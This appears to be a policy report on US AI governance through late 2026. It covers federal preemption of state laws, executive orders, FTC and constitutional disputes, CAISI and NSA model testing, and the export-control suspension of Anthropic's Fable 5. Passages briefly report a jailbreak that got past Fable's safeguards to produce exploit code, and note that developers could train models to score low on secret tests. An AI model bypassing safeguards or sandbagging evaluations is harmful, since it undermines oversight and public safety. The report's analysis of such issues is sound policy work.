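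Congress left preemption out of the defense bill but included a good deal of other AI policy. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, points out that the bill became law with a whole title on AI and other emerging technologies, plus AI provisions scattered through its 1,259 pages. According to Kraus, most of the AI legislation Congress has passed since late 2022 has come through this annual bill.

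### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, within days of Congress releasing a defense bill without preemption. The order, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), commits the United States to maintaining "global AI dominance" by means of a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". It makes three complaints about state laws:

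- Fifty different regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups.
- Some states require companies to build ideological bias into their models. The order's example is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado has since replaced.
- Some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders.

These complaints are a poor fit for the state laws on catastrophic risk. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts nearly all start-ups from most of its duties, and the law does not tell companies what answers their models should give. The patchwork complaint is also weak, since New York and Illinois copied most of California's wording. The complaint about borders is more plausible, because New York's law covers any frontier model that operates in the state, wherever its developer built it.

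The order directed two of Trump's advisers to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws. The draft had to leave in place state laws on child safety, AI computing and data centers, the state's own purchase and use of AI, and other topics to be decided later. These exemptions, which Obernolte found reassuring, apply only to the proposed legislation and not to the parts of the order that take effect without Congress, chiefly lawsuits and conditions on grants.

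The order omits severe risk. It treats national security as a benefit of leading in AI, never as something a model might endanger. The administration was already aware of such risk. The order assigns the special advisor for AI and the president's science assistant to draft the legislation. David Sacks and Michael Kratsios held those posts five months earlier, when they signed the Action Plan, which included a warning about weapons.

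Disclosure, the main tool of the state laws on catastrophe, comes up twice in the order. Trump directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. He also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. He did not specify what companies would report under that standard or what danger the reports would help prevent.

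### The White House recommendations of March 2026

The White House released its draft legislation, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on March 20, 2026, as a four-page list of requests to Congress without statutory language. According to the document, a federal framework is meant to protect Americans' rights, support innovation and prevent a patchwork of state rules that would hurt competitiveness. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, contrasts the document with earlier White House AI documents, which set out high-level strategy without explicitly asking Congress to legislate.

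The framework names far more everyday harms than the order did, including the sexual exploitation of children, self-harm by minors, scams that impersonate people, higher electricity bills near data centers, unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or face, and government censorship. The accompanying press release, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), explains this emphasis by noting that some Americans feel uncertain about how AI will affect "their children’s wellbeing or their monthly electricity bill".

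Only one bullet point covers frontier models, in a section on communities, between bullets on fighting scams and giving grants to small businesses. It recommends that Congress ensure national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand what these models can do and "any associated national security considerations". The agencies should then plan how to "mitigate potential concerns", partly by consulting developers. This assigns the risk to existing agencies but gives them no power over a developer that declines to be consulted. It also does not specify whether the concerns include weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

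For children, by contrast, the White House asked Congress to require that AI services likely to be used by minors include features that reduce the risk of exploitation and self-harm. It also wanted age checks, such as a parent's confirmation. Companies would therefore have a federal duty to protect a teenager from a harmful chatbot, but not to check whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen.

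States would keep their general laws, including those on children, fraud and consumer protection. They would also keep control over where data centers go and how their own agencies use AI. But they could not "regulate AI development", which the White House considers inherently interstate, with "key foreign policy and national security implications". That would presumably rule out SB 53's safety frameworks, which cover unreleased models.

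This is a reasonable argument for federal responsibility. A stolen frontier model or an AI-designed pathogen would not stay within one state, and state officials lack access to most classified intelligence. But the argument supports replacing state safety duties with federal ones, and the White House proposed no federal duties for frontier developers. It also asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, preferring industry-led standards and existing regulators for each sector. A medical AI product already has a regulator under that approach, but the recommendations do not name one for training general-purpose models.

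The White House also wanted to stop states from penalizing developers for a third party's crimes involving their models. If a terrorist used a model to build a weapon, this limit could prevent a state from fining the developer, even if the developer had poor safeguards. The recommendations do not explain how the limit fits with the promise to let states enforce general laws against AI developers.

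| Plan | Stated purpose | Harms named | State laws spared | Severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, House version (May 2025) | Modernize federal computer systems | None | Laws that help AI deployment; general laws that treat AI like other technology; later, criminal provisions | Omitted |
| Moratorium, Senate version (June 2025) | Beat China; prevent a patchwork | Losing the AI race; conflicting state rules | Technology-neutral laws; all laws of states that refused the money, according to Cruz | Omitted |
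| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Global AI dominance | Red tape; ideological bias; theft and misuse of AI | "Prudent" laws | Weapons and cyberattacks assigned to CAISI and other agencies; DNA-screening duty on federally funded institutions |
| Defense bill attempt (late 2025) | No published text | Overregulation and "Woke AI", in Trump's post | Unknown | Unknown |
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | Global AI dominance | Patchwork; ideological bias; laws that reach across state borders | Child safety; data centers; the state's own use of AI (in the proposed legislation only) | Omitted |
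| White House recommendations (March 2026) | Protect rights; support innovation; prevent a patchwork | Harm to children; scams; electricity costs; digital replicas; censorship | General laws; zoning; the state's own use of AI | Unspecified national security concerns assigned to existing agencies |

### What does "minimally burdensome" mean?

The December order and the March recommendations both call for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, but neither defines the phrase. The recommendations come closest, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard consistent with these recommendations", so the other recommendations are the only guide to what it means. They favor one national rule over fifty state ones, existing regulators over a new one, and industry standards over government ones. They also warn Congress against vague content standards and "open-ended liability" in rules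 on children.

The phrase still allows for new rules, since the same document calls for new duties to protect children. An AI company that operates only in a state with no AI laws would therefore face more regulation under the White House's standard than it does now if minors use its product.

The smallest burden a rule can impose usually depends on what the rule is meant to achieve. American courts apply a similar-sounding test in some constitutional cases, asking whether the government chose the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. If the goal were to keep the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic below some level, the minimal burden might be heavy, and could even include a federal license if nothing lighter would work. The phrase would then leave room for strict rules, though whether light ones can control such risks is a separate dispute.

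The stated goal of Trump's order is American dominance in AI. A federal rule requiring companies to protect their model weights from Chinese spies could easily serve that goal, because a theft would shrink the American lead. A rule requiring them to test whether a model helps amateurs make nerve gas would be harder to justify on those grounds, since an attack might kill thousands of people without helping China catch up. Supporters of the testing rule could reply that a disaster would turn the public against AI and the country would then lose its lead. That argument is plausible, but the White House did not make it in either document.

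The vagueness is politically useful because a company that wants no safety duties and a legislator who wants a few well-chosen ones can both support a "minimally burdensome" standard. They would discover their disagreement only when someone had to write the bill.

### The change after spring 2026

Two House bills from summer 2026, the June draft of the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act in July, directly addressed catastrophic risk. The June draft included a part on "Transparency, Independent Verification, and Whistleblower Protections", according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. It would have required large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risk, as SB 53 does. It would also have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, partly to license independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies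 that judge whether a developer's risk controls are adequate. Both bills still preempted state laws, but their sponsors were now offering federal safety duties in exchange. The White House moved in the same direction in June with an executive order on reviewing advanced models.

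## Can the White House block state laws without Congress?

The White House cannot repeal a state law. In the year after President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, it does not appear to have won a court ruling against one either. Trump ordered federal agencies to sue states, withhold grants from them, and argue that existing federal law overrides some of their AI laws. By early December 2026, most of this work was late or unfinished. The administration has had more success pressuring state politicians, most clearly in Utah, where a bill on frontier models failed after the White House objected to it.

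### What the order has produced

| Tool | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | In place since January 9; the department has backed private suits against Colorado and Minnesota |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Apparently still unpublished |
| Conditions on leftover broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Partial guidance in September; no sign that a state has lost money over an AI law |
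| Conditions on other discretionary grants | None | No known agreement by a state to stop enforcing an AI law |
| FCC proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list |
| FTC statement on state laws that alter model outputs | March 11, 2026 | Draft issued July 1; no final version |

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the AI Litigation Task Force a day before the deadline. Its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the task force filed no lawsuits in its first weeks, partly because the Commerce Department was supposed to identify which laws to target first.

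The Justice Department has since supported two lawsuits that xAI had started. In April 2026 it joined a case against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. In August it filed a statement of interest in a case against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a statement gives the government's view without making it a party. Neither law deals with catastrophes. In November the department created another AI task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026).

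Neither the Justice Department nor any company appears to have challenged SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 in court. The closest case is xAI's suit against a different California law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend that law while the case continued. Frontier developers have little reason to sue over SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill before Governor Newsom signed it, and the law requires documents that the major developers were already publishing.

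The Commerce Department's list matters because other tools depend on it. It must cover laws that make AI models change truthful outputs, as well as disclosure laws that may be unconstitutional, which could include SB 53. But the department had not published the list by late April, six weeks after the deadline, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). It does not appear to have published it since.

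#### Broadband money

States on the Commerce list are supposed to lose part of their BEAD broadband money. The penalty applies to "non-deployment funds", the money left over once a state has paid for building networks. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the program, postponed its guidance on these funds in March, when about $21 billion was at stake, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026).

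In a June letter released by Rep. McClain Delaney's office (2026), members of Congress argued that the delay was unlawful because the BEAD statute requires NTIA to approve each state's plans for both kinds of spending together. Neenan (2026) reported in *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* that in September NTIA assigned some of the leftover money to a new round of bidding and promised to explain other uses later. States were still waiting at the end of that month, according to Keith (2026) in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

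A state that lost federal grant money over its AI law would have a good case. Under the Supreme Court's spending decisions, a condition on a federal grant must be clear and relate to the program's purpose, and an agency generally cannot add conditions that Congress did not authorize. Congress created BEAD in 2021 to build broadband networks and attached no condition about AI laws. Trump's order requires NTIA to explain how differing state AI laws could undermine broadband projects, presumably to tie the condition to the program's purpose. The order also limits the penalty to "the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and federal law may not allow much.

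Trump also asked agencies to consider attaching conditions to their other discretionary grants. A state with an AI law that conflicts with the order's policy could be eligible only if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the grant period. This could suspend a safety law without a court ruling, and a state that needed the money might never contest the condition.

#### The FCC

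The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models, which is the task closest to SB 53's subject. Its 90-day period starts only when Commerce publishes its list, so it has probably not started. The FCC would also have to find a statute that lets it set such a standard. Congress put it in charge of communications by wire and radio, which do not include training an AI model.

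### The FTC's theory of implied preemption

The Federal Trade Commission produced its legal argument almost four months late, in a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Both sitting commissioners voted to seek comments on it.

The FTC assumes that AI companies have led people to expect accurate answers that serve the user's goals. In its view, a company therefore deceives its customers if it secretly steers its model toward another goal, such as an ideological one. The FTC adds that a company cannot excuse deception by pointing to a state law, because federal law must prevail over a state law that requires deception. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that ordinary errors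 caused by the technology's limits do not count as deception under this theory, which concerns deliberate steering.

The FTC Act does not expressly displace state AI laws, so the agency relies on conflict preemption. The FTC (2026) announced that a law like Colorado's, its main example, is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

The main weakness in this theory is that a company can avoid deceiving anyone by telling users what its model is designed to do. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) reports that the FTC accepts this if the disclosure is clear, conspicuous and repeated. A company could therefore obey both governments by adjusting its model to comply with Colorado's law and telling its users. The FTC could instead argue obstacle preemption, on the grounds that state laws push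 companies into changes that are hard to disclose fully. That argument seems too broad, since almost any state rule about a product might tempt a seller to hide something.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argues that the agency has no power to do this. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) points out that the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, that Congress has passed no law preempting state AI rules, and that attempts to pass one have failed. EPIC also rejects the theory of deception because it thinks a company that breaks a state consumer protection law is more likely to be deceiving people than one that follows it.

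EPIC is right that a policy statement cannot displace a state law. But the FTC would reply that Section 5, which Congress passed, displaces the state law, and that the agency is only explaining how. The dispute therefore depends on whether the state law actually conflicts with Section 5. A judge would decide that independently, and the FTC's view has carried less weight since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

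The FTC's draft has found few defenders. Miller and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns*, reported that even supporters of preemption worried about free speech or doubted that the draft would work. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, had warned in February that the agency has limited power to override state law. The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argued in a joint comment that the draft would have the FTC judge which AI answers are accurate enough, in violation of the First Amendment. They also feared that the draft's vague terms would let officials pressure developers informally.

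Even if a court accepted the theory, it would barely affect the laws on catastrophic risk, because SB 53 does not dictate what a company's model should answer. For example, a company's safety framework might commit it to making its model refuse requests for help with nerve agents. Such a refusal puts the company's goal ahead of the user's, but it contains no false statement, and SB 53 requires the company to publish how it reduces such risks. The state law therefore produces some of the disclosure that the FTC wants, although a long document on the company's website might not be prominent enough for the agency. Arnold & Porter also considers it arguable that transparency and risk management laws can coexist with Section 5.

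### Would a disclosure law survive a constitutional challenge?

The order suggests two main grounds for lawsuits: that a state law conflicts with existing federal regulations, or that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. It also allows any other ground the attorney general chooses. The argument from existing regulations is the weakest against SB 53, because no federal regulation sets different requirements for how frontier developers handle catastrophic risk.

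#### Interstate commerce

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily, even when Congress has not acted. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause, and Trump's complaint that states regulate beyond their borders draws on it.

The Supreme Court weakened that complaint in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in very tight confinement. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so most of the cost fell on farmers there. All nine justices rejected the pork producers' argument that state laws with large effects outside the state should be treated as almost automatically invalid. They kept the core rule against protectionism, which the producers did not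 accuse California of breaking.

SB 53 is even harder to describe as protectionist. It applies the same duties to developers from every state, and several of the companies with the heaviest duties, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are based in California.

A challenger could still argue that the law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. In *Ross*, five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but one of the five believed that judges could not weigh such different costs and benefits against each other, so the producers lost. A stronger case might succeed. But SB 53 mostly requires paperwork from very large companies, while the state can point to its interest in preventing mass deaths. The similar laws in New York and Illinois also do not impose conflicting requirements on companies.

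The one weak spot in California's law is that, unlike New York's, it does not require a model to have any connection to the state. If a company trained and used a model only in Texas and never offered it to Californians, California's demand for confidential summaries of its internal risks would look like regulating conduct entirely outside California. A court could probably solve this by reading the law more narrowly instead of striking it down.

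The argument would be stronger against a state that tried to control training itself than against one that only required companies to publish a document, which does not force them to build their models differently. Developers generally train a frontier model once for the whole country, so a state that required them to change or delay training would be setting a national rule. The bill to slow AI development that California's attorney general has backed could face this objection.

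#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment, which restricts laws that force people or companies to speak, is the more serious threat to SB 53. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts generally uphold a law requiring a business to disclose information about its own product if the information is factual and uncontroversial, the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate state interest, and complying is not unduly burdensome. Courts are much stricter when a state makes a company express an opinion on a disputed question.

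SB 53 contains both kinds of duty. An incident report is mostly factual, and the company sends it to the state instead of publishing it. The basic facts in a transparency report are uncontroversial. But the published summaries of catastrophic risk assessments involve judgment. Experts disagree about those risks, and a company might object to describing its product as a possible cause of mass death.

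Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California would help a challenger. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court sided with Musk's social media company against a law requiring platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it held that California probably could not require online companies to assess and report the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material.

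California has a reasonable answer. Both of those laws concerned companies' views about lawful speech, whereas SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. SB 53 also leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer and allows it to redact trade secrets. Securities law has long required public companies to describe the risks they face. Most of the statute would probably survive for these reasons, but the published risk assessments are more vulnerable to challenge. A court could reject them and leave the incident reports and whistleblower protections in place.

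The Justice Department would have trouble bringing this challenge alone, because the speech rights belong to the companies. It would probably have to wait for a developer to sue and then support the lawsuit, as it did in Minnesota.

### Colorado and Utah

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued in April 2026, arguing among other things that the law violated its freedom of speech. The Justice Department joined later that month, arguing that the law violated equal protection because it made companies guard against unintended differences between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. That argument does not apply to a law like SB 53, which does not deal with discrimination.

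No court had ruled on either claim when Governor Jared Polis signed the milder replacement on May 14. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

Colorado's leaders already wanted to change the law. Polis had asked legislators to revise it when he signed it in 2024, and they had postponed it until June 2026 before xAI sued. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but legislators might well have replaced the law that spring anyway, so the timing does not show that the administration caused the change. In its July draft, the FTC also criticized the new version for potentially making developers liable when their customers' use of AI leads to discriminatory results.

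Utah is better evidence of deterrence and involves a more relevant kind of law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, introduced a bill that would have required frontier developers to publish plans for protecting the public and children. In February 2026 the administration sent a letter calling the bill "unfixable", and the bill later died in the state Senate. The letter had no legal force, and Trump had promised in his order that his legislative proposal would not preempt state child safety laws.

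Many state bills fail without White House opposition, so Fiefia's might have failed anyway. But by calling the bill unfixable, the administration signaled that no amendment would meet its objections. A Republican legislator who voted for it would have had to openly defy a Republican president. The White House also intervened over AI bills in other Republican states, and Axios called the result an "ad-hoc, whack-a-mole approach" in place of a federal policy.

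So far, the order has deterred some state legislation, but there is no sign that it has legally displaced any. Deterrence is hard to measure because bills that legislators decide not to introduce leave no record. It is also easier to reverse than preemption by Congress. Utah can still pass Fiefia's bill in a later session, but passing it would be pointless if a federal statute barred states from regulating the subject.

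The order has not slowed state lawmaking overall. EPIC counted around 1,400 state AI bills introduced by the middle of 2026, compared with just over 1,200 in all of 2025. The governors of New York and Illinois, both Democrats, signed the final versions of their frontier AI laws months after Trump issued the order. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that California accepted its broadband money in November while disputing the federal conditions. The state rules it insisted on keeping covered net neutrality and phone companies' duty to serve everyone in their area. SB 53 also remained in force.

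## How does the federal government handle severe AI risk now?

No federal statute sets safety duties for frontier developers. The government relies instead on voluntary agreements to test new models and on general powers that Congress granted for other purposes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic, and the company's two newest models went offline worldwide for more than two weeks.

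### The reporting duties of 2023

For a while, frontier developers had to report to the federal government about their models. President Joe Biden imposed this requirement in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later used in SB 53, and set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A company had to report any current or planned training of such a model, how it protected the training process and the weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests (deliberate attempts to make it do something dangerous).

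President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave no official the power to stop a model, whatever companies reported, but it let the government learn about a dangerous model before the public could use it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, according to a legal summary on Mondaq, and he didn't need a vote in Congress. Since then, no federal law has required a company to tell the government that it is training a frontier model.

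### Voluntary testing by CAISI

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under Biden. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to testing in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the center has since renegotiated those agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that in late June the White House was still urging Meta to join.

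By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testing shows what a model could do for someone who stole its weights or bypassed its safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The laws in California, New York and Illinois give no state official comparable access.

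According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That list does not include loss of control, which is one of the three routes to catastrophe in SB 53.

A developer whose model does badly can fix the problem or release the model as it is. NIST's announcement sets no pass mark or penalty and gives the aim only as "driving voluntary product improvements". CAISI also has no statute of its own. Roll Call reported that the House draft of June 2026 would have established it in law. Until Congress does that, a commerce secretary could probably shrink the program without anyone's permission.

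### The June 2026 order on frontier models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. Bullock recounts that Trump administration officials had dismissed the security risks of AI for months, but some now talked about licensing frontier models the way the Food and Drug Administration licenses drugs. Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version on June 2, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

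The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence agency. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order then offers developers three options:

- They can ask whether a model under development is covered.
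- They can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
- They can work with the government to choose those partners.

All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or preclearance. The order covers models based only on their cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall outside its definition.

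The order also set up a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure find and patch software flaws together. The clearinghouse may be more useful than the reviews against some attackers, because no one can exploit a patched flaw, including people who use foreign models that no American agency has reviewed.

Officials presented the finished review framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on August 4, and the companies agreed to it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The White House had not published the framework by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) or by mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

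Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but that officials have not clearly defined either condition. "National security risks" could be broader than the order's cyber test. Officials from several agencies will review models close to launch. During a review, the model stays in a high-security environment with limited employee access. If that limit applies to the developer's own staff, as Nolan suspects, the review would restrict internal use of a new model, whereas SB 53 only requires companies to assess and describe it.

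The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These include the Chinese models that most worry U.S. officials, though a voluntary American review would not have covered those anyway.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the secrecy: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." There is a decent reason to keep the cyber tests secret, since a developer could train its model to score low on them. But that does not justify withholding the list of agencies involved or what happens after a bad result. The government does not appear to have published the outcome of any review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the process has ever held back a dangerous model.

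### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

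Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past those safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays this down, reporting that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tried could write the same code, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government does not appear to have published any evidence against it.

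On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but he threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

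Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. It said it supported letting the government block unsafe models, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process. It also argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow bypass of this kind, new releases across the industry would essentially stop.

On June 26, after negotiations, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The same day, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

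Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also stopped more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable became publicly available again the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for research.

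### Was the Fable order lawful?

The Commerce Department fairly often sends "is informed" letters, which privately notify a company that it needs a license for certain exports. It has used them mostly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic directive unprecedented.

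According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

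The main doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who prompts Fable receives an answer but not the model's weights or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacks that power now.

The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on a huge number of its answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply would probably fail. The export rules do not treat a company's sharing of compiled software with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Distillation copies a model in a similarly indirect way.

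The letter's scope is also hard to justify, because it used a regulation about hostile military intelligence services to cut off Canadians. One Fable customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the judge with little to decide.

Four House members, two from each party, asked the department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies. Their Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls (2026), released by Representative Sam Liccardo's office, also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first. One signer was Jay Obernolte, the leading House advocate of preemption. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the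 department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the department did not need an interagency review to send such letters, S&P Global reported.

Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority for the order was plausible but the facts were unclear.

### Do existing powers suffice?

Kessler made the best case that they do. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The episode partly supports him. The department acted three days after the release, far faster than it could have written a regulation. In under three weeks it had a stronger safeguard from one leading developer and a cautious release from another.

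But Anthropic complied within hours, so nobody knows whether the power would survive a court challenge from a company that refused. Export controls also restrict only foreigners' access, so a developer that could verify nationality could have kept selling Fable to Americans, some of whom might misuse it. An export letter also could not stop a company from training a model or letting its American staff use it. The power would have done almost nothing to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI's own tests.

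Other observers concluded that the government improvised because it lacked proper rules. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that officials use blunt measures because the country has no trusted process for evaluating frontier models and no proportionate remedies. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points out that the administration had long attacked the idea of a licensing regime, then created "the worst version of one", an arbitrary system that acts after a model's release.

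This criticism came from the left and the right. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the review framework voluntary "in name only", and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says much the same of the June order. Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have imposed a licensing system without a statute. The threat of another export letter may work much like a licensing system, but without the hearings and published criteria that a licensing statute would normally include.

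The critics have the stronger argument. Even after helping to test Fable, the government had published no standard for what kind of bypass would justify a recall, so Anthropic could not have known in advance what it had to prevent. The company has since proposed a scale that rates a bypass by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The lack of a standard also added to suspicion that the order was a punishment, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February.

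A statute could make officials give their reasons for a ban and set out what a company must do to end it. It would not guarantee better decisions, and a slow procedure could be dangerous in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act proposes emergency powers written for frontier models.

### What exists in law and what depends on agreement

The table shows the position in early December 2026. No federal agency appears to have gained new legal powers over frontier models as a result of the laboratories' own warnings that autumn.

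| Function | Basis | What the government can do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance information | Agreement only | Learn about new models from developers that choose to share them | No federal duty to report since January 2025 |
| Testing | Agreement only | Test models through CAISI and the NSA-led process | No known pass mark; no duty to act on a bad result |
| Power to stop a model | Law written for other purposes | Require a license for access by foreigners | Does not reach training or use by American staff; disputed legal basis |
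| Legal review | Law, but limited | Defend its order in court after the fact | No right to a hearing before an order takes effect |

Courts have limited power to review these decisions. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export law from the statute that normally lets courts review agency actions. A company or customer generally has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and cannot win just by showing that the decision was unreasonable. Fable was back online before any such argument could have affected the outcome.

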